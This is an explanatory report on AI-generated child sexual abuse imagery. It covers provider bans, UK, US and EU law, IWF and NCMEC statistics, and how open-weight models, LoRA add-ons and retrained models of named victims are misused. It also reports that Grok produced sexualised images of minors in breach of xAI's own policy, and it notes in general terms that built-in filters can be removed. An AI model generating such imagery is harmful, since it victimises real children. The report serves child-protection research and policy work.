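# Child-safety prohibitions on AI image generators: documented breaches and how regulators responded

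## What do image-generator providers forbid, and what counts as a breach?

AI image generators make pictures from written descriptions or alter photographs that users supply. The dominant kind, the diffusion model, starts from random visual noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits the description. According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), sexual misuse of image generators widened sharply after developers released diffusion models openly in 2021 and 2022, which made them accessible to people with no technical training.

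The major providers all forbid sexual imagery of children. People have still made large numbers of these images with models they downloaded and retrained, with "nudify" apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Investigations, lawsuits and new criminal laws have followed.

### The terms

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that the law treats as showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a child as anyone under eighteen, the most widely accepted international definition. It distinguishes CSAM from non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual or nude imagery of a real, identifiable person made or shared without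 that person's consent. CSAM is never consensual, and in some legal systems it includes images of children who do not exist.

AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made wholly or partly with an AI system. It may show an invented child or be an altered version of an ordinary photograph of a real child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that even an image of an invented child can involve real victims, because the model may have been trained on abuse images and the face may resemble an identifiable child.

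Several studies count sexualised images of children, including pictures that may not meet any legal definition of CSAM. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled Grok's output around New Year 2026. It classed a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or with bodily fluids, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes one of the group's examples, in which a user had Grok turn a child's before-school selfie into a picture of her in a bikini. This is clearly a sexualised image of a child, but whether it is also CSAM depends on the jurisdiction.

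### One picture under three legal systems

Someone might use an AI model to make a realistic, sexualized image of a fictional child and keep it on a home computer.

In England and Wales, it is a crime to make or possess an indecent photorealistic AI image of a child. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers such images as "pseudo-photographs", and indecency includes erotic poses as well as sexual acts. Cartoon-like images fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which has its own threshold for "prohibited images".

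US federal law gives a less certain answer. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that free-speech protection extends to wholly synthetic pictures, except those that are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a statute tied to the Court's older test for obscenity. Under that test, material is obscene if an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, if it is patently offensive, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues observe that this judgement depends on context and cannot be made from the image alone. By their account, federal law covers possession of AI-generated material only when the material shows an identifiable real child, is indistinguishable from a real child, or is obscene. The lifelike picture might be covered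 as indistinguishable, though that ground is in some tension with the 2002 ruling. A cartoon version would be covered only if it were obscene. Most states have their own offences for creating and distributing synthetic CSAM.

The European Union sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own criminal code, and its standard on AI imagery is still changing. Euronews (2025) reported that in December 2024 the Council, which represents national governments, adopted a position that did not criminalise AI-generated abuse material, although the European Parliament wanted it to. The two sides reached a deal on 22 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). According to ECPAT, a child-protection network, the new definition clearly covers AI-generated content, even when someone makes it for personal use (*A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead*). The deal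 was provisional and needed formal approval, after which governments would have three years to change their codes (The Brussels Times, *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*). Until they do, whether AI-generated abuse material is a crime can differ between member states.

### Who classifies, receives and enforces

Most such images never come before a judge. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity and Europe's largest hotline for this material, assess images against UK law, grade them by severity and seek their removal. The IWF also shares a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images, with technology companies. The list held more than 2.7 million hashes when the model developer Black Forest Labs arranged to use it. A hash can match only an image that somebody has already found and assessed, so the list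 can't be used to identify newly generated images.

In the United States, a platform that becomes aware of CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that NCMEC reviews each report and sends it to law enforcement. NCMEC is a clearing house and has no power to punish a provider.

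Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has powers over providers because it enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires user-to-user and search services to take proportionate measures against illegal content and reasonable steps to remove it once they know of it. Its strictest duties apply to CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery. The police deal with the individual who made the image.

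### What the providers' rules cover

Five providers matter most for the cases that follow, and each publishes its rules: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) and Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026). SpaceXSI is the current name of xAI, and "xAI" below refers to the company under either name. Unlike the other three, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs are known chiefly for image models that users can download.

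| Provider | Rule on minors | Reach | Reporting promise in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No CSAM, "whether or not any portion is AI generated"; no "sexualizing children" | All OpenAI services | Reports to NCMEC |
| Google | No content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation" | Google products that refer to the policy | None; Google makes the promise elsewhere |
| xAI (SpaceXSI) | No "sexualizing or exploiting children" | Consumers, developers and businesses | Reports to NCMEC |
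| Stability AI | No CSAM; no "suggestive depictions of minors" | Hosted products and weights on a user's own machine | Reports to "the appropriate authorities" |
| Black Forest Labs | No CSAM; no minors shown in any sexual manner | Services, models and altered versions of the models | None |

The wording varies, but nearly all providers' rules prohibit more than the criminal law does. A ban on sexualising children or on suggestive depictions covers the selfie edited to show a child in a bikini, whether or not a jury would find it obscene. The rules of Adobe, which makes image-editing software, reflect this difference. Adobe removes any prohibited content that users share, but it leaves material in private storage if it falls short of the legal definition, although it may close the user's account.

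xAI's ban is older than the Grok affair. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* already listed "the sexualization or exploitation of children" among forbidden uses, and Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) described Grok's pictures of minors in minimal clothing as an apparent violation of the company's own policy. The current text also names "undressing or nudifying real persons". So whatever went wrong with Grok, a missing rule on children was not the cause.

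These documents mostly set out what users may not do with the product, and leave open what the product is able to do. Black Forest Labs even makes users responsible for reviewing each output. The clearest exception is Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, in which Google says that Gemini itself should not generate outputs that exploit or sexualise children. Google concedes on the same page that Gemini may sometimes break its guidelines.

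### What "zero tolerance" promises

X's *Child safety* (2024) bans child-abuse content, including media made with generative AI, whatever the user's intent. The policy governs posts on the platform and is separate from xAI's rules for Grok. X may remove abuse imagery even if the user posted it in outrage. In most cases it immediately and permanently suspends the user, though for certain violations it may only require them to delete the post. It reports accounts that share such content to NCMEC. The policy exempts only discussion that does not glorify abuse, survivors' accounts without explicit details, conversations about seeking help, and advocacy that neither shares nor links to the material.

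OpenAI's policy, described in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), is stricter in one respect. The company bans any user who attempts to generate or upload CSAM and reports them to NCMEC, so a user can lose their account over a request the model refused. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models get more leeway. OpenAI notifies them when one of their users makes such an attempt, and bans the developer only if a persistent pattern goes uncorrected.

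Under a zero-tolerance rule, no purpose excuses the content, the user loses the account, and the authorities receive a report. Google's rules do not quite fit this description. Its general policy ends with a clause that allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, and the clause does not exclude child abuse content from those exceptions. Google is unlikely to intend the clause to cover CSAM, since its *Responsible AI and Child Sexual Abuse and Exploitation Online* (2025) describes a flat ban on storing, sharing or creating it, backed by filters that users cannot adjust. For violations of the generative AI policy in general, Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes notifying the user first and imposing further consequences for repeat violations.

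All of this concerns what a company does about users who break its rules. A provider can ban every offender it catches and still run a system that produces the forbidden images on request. In January 2026, X said it still had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and, in the same announcement, promised changes to stop Grok from making sexualised images of people without their consent, according to The Record's *Elon Musk's X says it will block Grok from making sexual images*.

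### The 2024 commitments

One set of promises does address the systems themselves. In April 2024 ten companies agreed to "Safety by Design" principles drawn up with the child-safety group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human, and an eleventh joined in July. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Neither xAI nor Black Forest Labs appears on the list in Thorn (2024) or in Thorn's follow-up of March 2025.

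The principles cover a model's development, its release and the period afterwards. During development, the signatories commit to detecting and removing CSAM from training data and reporting what they confirm. They also commit to addressing the risk of training on both pictures of children and adult sexual content, which a model may be able to combine. They are to test, within the law, whether their models can produce abuse imagery, and to work on ways of marking output as AI-made. At release, they are to assess a model and put mitigations in place before hosting it, and to keep other people's abusive models off their platforms as far as they can. Afterwards, they are to remove nudify services and purpose-built abuse models from their platforms and search results.

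These commitments demand much more than an acceptable-use policy, but they are voluntary and some of the wording is soft. Companies agree to "endeavor" to provide safety information and to add watermarks "as technically feasible". The signatories also agreed to publish their progress for outsiders to see, a promise that Thorn (2025) repeated when it collected their reports.

### Who is in a position to enforce the rule

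A ban on sexual imagery of children means something different for each kind of product, because the person able to enforce it changes.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. After release, nobody can enforce its terms of use. Stability AI applies its policy even to weights on a user's own machine, but the stated penalty is loss of access to its products and services, which matters little to someone who already has the file. Developers can require contact details and acceptance of the rules before a download. This records who downloaded the model but, as Mai and colleagues note, does not constrain what they do with it afterwards. Websites that host altered versions can remove them, but not once the files move to private channels. Developers have their best chance to prevent misuse before release, when they choose training data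 and safeguards. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) offers early results from outside evaluations of such safeguards, though Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that determined users can undo even the more robust ones by further training.

Operators of nudify services could enforce a rule against pictures of minors, since the images pass through their own systems, but their business is abuse. Mai and colleagues note that researchers cannot simply report weaknesses to these operators, as they would to an ordinary software company, because the operators profit from the capability and a warning would help them evade detection. For many of these services, then, a ban on pictures of minors in the terms is likely to be only a formality. General-purpose apps are not reliably better. In an audit of 155 face-swap services that the same study cites, 70% complied with requests for nude images.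 The audit concerned nudity in general, so it bears only indirectly on children.

The provider of a hosted chatbot such as Grok, ChatGPT or Gemini runs the model on its own computers, and every request passes through them. It can refuse the request, check the picture before delivery, close the account and file a report. When a hosted service produces forbidden imagery, the user's breach of the terms explains only part of the failure, because the provider could have detected the imagery.

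### What counts as a breach

In the cases that follow, a breach is output that the provider's rules or the operator's own terms forbid and that a hotline, regulator, court or published study has documented. It need not be a crime. The bikini edit of the selfie counts because it violates xAI's policy, whether or not it was also illegal.

A user who asks for CSAM and is refused has broken OpenAI's rules, but this does not count as a breach because the safeguard worked. Uploads do not count either, because they show what users gave the system, not what it generated. In 2024, for example, Google reported to NCMEC more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM that people had submitted as prompts to its generative AI products. An anonymous post claiming to have bypassed a filter is at most a lead until someone with the legal authority or a sound method has examined the result.

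Who documented a breach also affects what it can prove. An IWF analyst judges whether an image meets a legal threshold. A research group may apply the wider test of sexualisation, often to a sample. A regulator may assess how the company met its duties without ruling on any single image.

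## How much AI-generated abuse imagery has been found, and what do the counts measure?

In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, and NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI. These figures can't be used to compare amounts of imagery, because the IWF counts files that a trained person has viewed and judged against UK law, while NCMEC counts reports. Nearly three quarters of the 1.5 million reports came from one company's scans of AI training data, and the company said those scans found no AI-generated material.

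### What the IWF counts

The IWF has 17 analysts, who search the internet for abuse material and follow up reports from the public, the police and companies. Each report covers one web address or one submission from a child, according to the IWF's *Types of Reports*, and a single address may hold thousands of images.

When IWF staff assess an image, they record the most serious activity shown and the age and sex of each child, and software then creates a hash of the file. The counting rules in the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* can raise or lower the totals. Exact copies share a hash, so staff do not assess them again, but changing a single pixel produces a new hash, and the altered copy counts as a new image. A collage of many pictures counts as one image, and a video counts as one item whether it lasts a few seconds or more than an hour.

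Adding counts of reports and images together would not produce a meaningful total, because the abuse of a single victim can be counted in many ways. Suppose a boy turns a classmate's school photograph into twenty fake nudes and posts them on two websites. If the IWF finds both pages, it logs two reports and twenty images. If the second site resized the pictures, every file there has a new hash and the IWF counts forty images. If the boy had pasted all twenty into one collage, it would count one image. If the classmate contacts the IWF herself, that makes a third report, and a US platform that notices the boy's account may also send one or more reports to NCMEC.

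Counting the children in the images is separate from counting the images. According to *Data collection*, by the child-protection organisation Safe Online, the IWF found in 2023 that 10% of abuse images showed two or more children, and when it began to tag each child separately, it recorded 70,898 additional children in 2024. That figure counts appearances, so a child who appears in many files may be counted more than once. Counts from AI-generated images are even less closely tied to the number of individual children, because the child may be invented and some creators generate large sets showing the same one.

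### Videos rose while still images fell

The 8,029 items were 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose steeply while still images fell. The 2024 figures below come from the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. The 2025 figures come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which also gives the number of videos in 2024. The still-image counts are the totals minus the videos.

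| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Realistic images and videos | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos among them | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images among them | 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |
| Non-photographic items, such as cartoons | 581 | 82 | −86% |

The result of the subtraction for 2025 matches the separate count of still images in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The percentage increase in videos is arithmetically correct, but it is so large because the IWF had found only 13 videos the year before.

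The legal test was the same in both years. With the cartoons included, the total rose by only 6%. The IWF gives 15,036 realistic items for the two years together, 56 fewer than the sum of its annual totals. Still images fell by about a third on either figure.

The IWF notes that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and how they search may well have changed. Its analysts also have the impression that people making this material moved from still images to video after several open video models came out in 2025, but the IWF does not record this.

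The 154% increase is in the number of reports, which grew much faster than the number of images and videos. Each report with realistic AI-generated imagery contained about 37 items on average in 2024 and about 16 in 2025, so the IWF found the material in more places but in smaller batches.

Half-year comparisons can mislead as well. The Japan Times (2025) reported a 400% increase in the first half of 2025, when the IWF recorded 210 webpages with AI-generated material, up from 42 in the first half of 2024. The full-year increase was much smaller because the IWF had found most of its 2024 cases in the second half of that year.

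The count of still images has since risen again. The IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, including images of children under two. It found 6,310, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That is 38% more than the 4,586 in the annual figures for 2025, and a later revision could explain the small difference from the headline's 40%. The new count leaves out videos, so it doesn't show whether they kept growing too. But the IWF found nearly as many stills in those six months as in all of 2024, which makes it hard to read the drop in 2025 as a lasting move away from them.

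### How severe the imagery is

UK sentencing guidelines sort abuse images into three categories. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers other indecent images, such as nude or partly nude sexual posing.

In 2025, the IWF placed 65% of AI-generated videos in Category A, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. Still images were generally less severe, with 23% of the AI-generated ones and 15% of the others in Category A. Another 64% of the AI-generated images were in Category C. By these figures, about two thirds of all AI-generated items in Category A were videos.

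Videos were graded as more severe than stills partly because staff grade a whole video by its worst moment. This does not explain why AI-generated videos were more severe than other videos, because staff grade both in the same way. One plausible reason is that a person using a generator can ask for any scene. Another is that the IWF's searches lead it to forums where users want extreme material. The Japan Times gave the share as 78% for the first six months, which implies that it fell to about 57% in the remaining six if the IWF did not revise its earlier count.

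### How analysts decide that an image is AI-made

All these figures depend on someone recognising that an image was AI-generated. In 2024, IWF analysts recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata (technical information stored in the file) suggested it was. Metadata sometimes identifies the software used, but people can remove it. Analysts had also come to associate AI images with an overly polished look. The IWF found that by 2025 this was no longer a reliable sign, because many AI images were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs.

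In the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), the charity's chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that staff can often identify some images as synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never happened. They can't do this for an invented child, or for a real child they have never seen.

When IWF analysts fail to recognise an image as AI-generated, they count it as a photograph. Even a low error rate could make the published count of AI images much too low, because they made up just 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. If one in a hundred of the images counted as photographs was AI-generated, the true number of AI images was about double the published one. Some of the fall in recorded AI still images in 2025 could also be due to analysts recognising a smaller share of them, since the images became more convincing that year.

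Mistakes in the other direction are also possible, but less likely because the label requires evidence from the source or metadata. Some files are borderline. The IWF has seen offenders use AI to sharpen old, low-resolution abuse imagery, which makes the result partly AI-made even though it shows abuse that took place.

The IWF misses other material because of where it can look and what it may count. Analysts cannot see files on personal computers or in encrypted private exchanges. The totals exclude the IWF's snapshot studies of a dark-web forum, as well as pictures that sexualise a child without meeting the criminal threshold. In October 2025 the IWF began to grade such pictures internally as "exploitative", along with some others, including images where it could not confirm the child's age. Staff put more than 72,000 images of all kinds into this category in just over two months. A selfie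 edited to show a girl in a bikini could well be graded this way, in which case the 8,029 would not include it.

The IWF's count is probably far below the total amount of AI-generated abuse imagery, and the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) warns against reading its findings as a measure of global prevalence. The count is reliable as a minimum because a trained person has assessed each item.

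### Why NCMEC's total reached 1.5 million

NCMEC's counts have grown much faster. Its CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public, received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports.

In July 2025 the New York Times published NCMEC's count of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first six months of the year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. The public did not learn what Amazon's reports were until January 2026, when Bloomberg established that the company had been checking material for training its AI models against hashes of known abuse images of real children and reporting every match to NCMEC. An Amazon spokesperson said none of the reports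 concerned AI-generated material. About 99.97% came from scans of "non-proprietary training data", according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*.

At least 78% of the reports in that half-year therefore involved no AI-generated imagery, according to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn. Many may not have involved abuse imagery of any kind, because Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which it acknowledged produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC could not separate the real matches from the false ones because Amazon sent neither the files nor their hashes. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that the volume was "really an outlier" and raised questions about where the data came from (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child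 sex abuse material*, 2026).

The reporting form made different kinds of cases easy to confuse because it had a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for newly generated images, written requests, uploads and old photographs in training data. Pfefferkorn faulted Amazon for sending reports that nobody could use and NCMEC for a form that did not distinguish these cases. NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding the system over several years, but that reports would still be only as good as the information companies chose to include.

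Researchers were still using the old reading months later. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the technical problems of preventing AI-generated CSAM, cites more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for the first half of 2025. That figure is lower than the New York Times's 485,000, and Amazon's 380,000 training-data reports would make up 86% of it. The paper compares the 440,000 with 7,000 reports for 2023 and 2024, but NCMEC's totals for those two years add up to nearly 72,000.

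Training data may have inflated the 2024 figure as well. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds that year, and if it ticked the AI box on most of them, those reports would make up nearly half of the 67,000.

In March 2026 NCMEC published a breakdown of the whole of 2025, in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
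| CSAM in training data, from other companies | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a written request | 30,000+ |
| Users altering or manipulating a CSAM file with an AI tool, without a written request | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000+ |

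Without Amazon, the rows add up to about 330,000. Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the 1.5 million total gives 400,000, and rounding probably explains why this is higher. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), a November article on data from the child-safety institute Childlight, used the 400,000 figure, with the warning that the number of reports is not the number of unique victims or images.

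NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a narrower figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM, the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows. Only the 7,000 reports in the third row clearly concern AI-generated CSAM that existed, and some of those were about possession, so the reporting company's product may not have made it. Another 30,000 reports were about attempts. In the remaining 145,000, a user put an existing abuse image into an AI tool, and NCMEC's description does not separate completed edits from any that a company blocked.

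Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". The 7,000 figure fits that conclusion, but the 145,000 figure is harder to dismiss because each successful edit would create a new abuse image of someone who was probably already a real victim. Determining how many edits succeeded would require the companies' own records.

NCMEC also counts files, which is closer to what the IWF measures. Its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Over the same three years, the companies that submitted the files marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated, although the form had included a box for this since October 2023. The box made AI reports look too numerous in 2025, but companies also left many AI-generated files unmarked.

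The number of reports also depends on which companies look and how they report. Just over 300 of the more than 2,000 companies registered with the CyberTipline filed any reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for over 75% of the total. A person who runs an open-weight model at home may never come to any company's notice. Comparisons with 2026 will need care, because NCMEC saw significant improvements early that year in the reports from Amazon AI Services and xAI. It had previously listed both among the companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to establish where an offence occurred. If Amazon also files fewer false matches, the total could fall sharply while the amount of AI-generated imagery rises.

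### Counting the children affected

Neither series shows how many children have found a fake sexual image of themselves. Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the British helpline Childline, comes closer, because under-18s in the UK use it to have sexual images of themselves taken down or blocked before they spread.

In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports that included at least some imagery the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal threshold for CSAM in 268 of these cases, up from 221 in 2025. The child, not the analysts, judged whether the imagery was fake. "Faked" also covers ordinary photo editing, so some cases may not have involved AI.

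Children have been able to tick the "faked" option only since 2025. If the IWF added it partway through the year, or if children took time to notice it, the increase looks bigger than it was. Still, the 397 reports were about a fifth of the 1,894 submissions to Report Remove in 2025. The true number of affected children is almost certainly higher, because a child must know that the picture exists, have heard of the service and be willing to use it. Boys are also overrepresented among those who contact the IWF's child reporting services, whereas girls appear in 97% of the AI-generated images that its analysts find elsewhere. These figures may therefore be especially likely to miss girls targeted by fakes.

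In the United States, NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM who were identified in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. This count is a minimum, because identifying a victim takes an investigation and often an arrest or a child coming forward.

Surveys suggest a far larger problem. In 2024 Thorn research cited by Kale and colleagues, one in 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. The same paper cites a 2025 Thorn finding that 13% of US victims of sexual extortion said the perpetrator had used AI to make the blackmail material. In a 2025 Australian survey of young people, 41% of extortion victims said someone had digitally manipulated the material. Both percentages apply only to extortion victims, not to children in general, and digital manipulation is a wider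 category than AI.

A survey can reach children who never told a hotline or the police, which probably explains most of the gap between the survey's figure of one in 17 and the few hundred known victims. But nobody checks the images, some of which might not meet a legal definition of CSAM, and teenagers may differ in what they call a deepfake nude. The survey also misses victims who don't know that classmates are sharing a fake of them.

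## How did openly released image models come to be used for abuse imagery?

In August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run at home. Users could switch off its built-in filter against sexual pictures. By the summer of 2023 the IWF had warned that people widely used open models to make CSAM. The BBC reported that Stable Diffusion was one of these models, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

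### What a developer gives up at release

The 2022 release included a filter that was separate from the model. After the model generated an image, the filter checked it and blanked it out if it looked sexual. Someone who downloads the model runs both steps on their own machine and can leave out the second. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that disabling a built-in filter takes only a minor change to the code.

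Developers can build a stronger safeguard by keeping either pictures of children or adult pornography out of the training data, so that the model is less able to combine the two. Research that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite suggests that this also makes a model harder to tamper with later, though further training can still undo the safeguard.

Such training now takes little computing power. Fine-tuning a whole model can mean adjusting billions of parameters, but a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra layers on a modest collection of pictures. An ordinary home computer can do this training, according to the IWF's 2026 report. The result is a small file that other people can load alongside the original model and use offline.

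Developers also cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A company can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once. It can publish a better version of a downloadable model, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it and pass it on.

### Two months on one forum

IWF analysts saw their first AI-generated abuse images in spring 2023. Many were easy to recognise as AI-generated because the backgrounds did not line up or the bodies were out of proportion. That September, the IWF collected every AI-generated image it could find in a month of posts on one dark web forum devoted to child abuse imagery.

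The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single forum over 30 days, according to its report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Staff set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts then spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing the other 11,108, an average of about 28 seconds per image. In March and April 2024, the IWF returned to the forum for another 30 days and assessed every image after removing duplicates. It published the comparison in *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024).

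| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images posted, with duplicates | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 | 12,148 |
| Criminal and realistic | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Criminal but non-photographic, such as cartoons | 416 | 527 |
| All criminal images | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| Category A share of realistic criminal images | 22% | 32% |

Users posted almost a third fewer images in the second period, but analysts found 18% more criminal ones. The criminal share of all posted images therefore rose from about 15% to about 25%. Among assessed images, the share was 27% and then 29%, but these percentages have different bases because in 2023 staff had removed plainly legal images before assessment. Ó Ciardha and colleagues mistakenly apply the 2023 figure to all posted images when they write that 27% of more than 20,000 images were illegal.

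The IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) reports that more than half of the realistic criminal images from 2023 showed children aged seven to ten, and two showed babies. By 2024 a larger share fell into Category A, the most severe. The IWF tentatively attributes this to people having more success with complex scenes involving several figures, which earlier models often got wrong. Analysts also found 2,980 images that they considered sexually exploitative of children but that fell below the criminal threshold.

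These counts come from one forum, whose users generally preferred milder imagery and pictures of girls. A few prolific members had made large batches of the images, so the totals could shift considerably if a handful of people changed their habits. The IWF described the wider growth up to spring 2024 as gradual, and thought the skill and hardware needed to run these models were holding it back.

Most of the files in the 2024 study had lost their metadata, but 1,290 still recorded the main model used to make the picture. At least 897 of these (70%) were made with a model that anyone could download from a public site. So at most 30% came from a main model that someone had retrained on CSAM, and the proportion was about the same among the criminal images. Some users had added LoRA files to the main model, and many of those files did appear to be trained on abuse imagery.

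The IWF warns that these 1,290 files probably came from the same few people. If they are typical, though, models that nobody had built for abuse could often produce abuse imagery, and the retrained add-ons mainly supplied specific details, such as the likeness of a particular child.

### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion's training data also included some actual CSAM. Its developers trained it on images from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the open web. The German non-profit LAION compiled the list, and Stability AI funded its development, according to 404 Media. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* showed that some of the links led to abuse images.

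David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and his colleagues used hash matching to search the LAION-5B training dataset for child sexual abuse images. They identified more than 1,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). The true number was almost certainly higher, because they didn't check most of the files and hash matching misses uncatalogued images.

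A thousand images in a dataset of five billion is one in five million, so they are unlikely to account for much of the model's ability to produce abuse imagery. That ability can come from combining ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography. The discovery was serious chiefly because the pictures showed real children being abused, and people had been copying them without checking. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would have CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that the dataset contained CSAM in public chats well before his report.

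LAION withdrew its datasets and later issued an updated version to deal with the problem, but this could not change the models that developers had already trained. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel therefore wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and wanted legitimate websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download.

### Models of individual children

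Offenders share the models that make abuse images as well as the images themselves. In 2024 the IWF found an anonymous web page linking to models fine-tuned to generate images of 128 named victims of sexual abuse. One depicted a girl the IWF calls Olivia, whose abuser recorded her between the ages of three and eight. In 2018, five years after her rescue, analysts found images of her at least 347 times in three months. The model was free and let anyone make new images of her in scenes that never took place. Possessing such a model was legal in the UK at the time.

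The IWF believes the person who shared those links is still active. In 2026 it reported that its analysts had counted 202 AI models on another dark-web forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims. Others reproduced those of child actors, influencers and young sports stars, who may never have appeared in abuse imagery before.

Forum members often give models away, along with the collections of abuse images needed to train more. The best-known makers gain a following, and one had received more than 3,000 thanks from other users. But on the open web, people advertise finished images and videos for sale.

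Retrained models may become less important. According to the IWF, some newer general models can produce a convincing likeness from a single picture with no extra training, so a lack of technical skill limits this abuse less than it did in 2024. Hosting sites that search for files trained on a particular child would find nothing to remove when the images were made this way.

The IWF's 2026 report still describes open-source systems as the "tool of choice" for people who generate CSAM. Analysts saw forum users advise one another against hosted tools, including Grok's image generator, because the company running the tool might identify them. Some forums ban members who try hosted tools. The threat of detection evidently deters at least these users, who are unusually careful about their anonymity, though casual users may think about it less.

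### Forty-one days on 4chan

People also use open models to make sexual imagery of real people of any age. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied one board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post a photograph and ask others to turn it into a fake nude or a sexual video. They collected 80,366 posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 items of AI-generated sexual imagery, about a third of them videos.

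Users made 16,876 requests and received a result for 22.6% of them. The real rate is likely somewhat higher because the researchers mostly matched requests to results by face recognition, which misses pictures where the face is unclear. Three quarters of the requests were for people who were not celebrities. Just 61 named accounts posted about a fifth of all the items, and the busiest posted 780.

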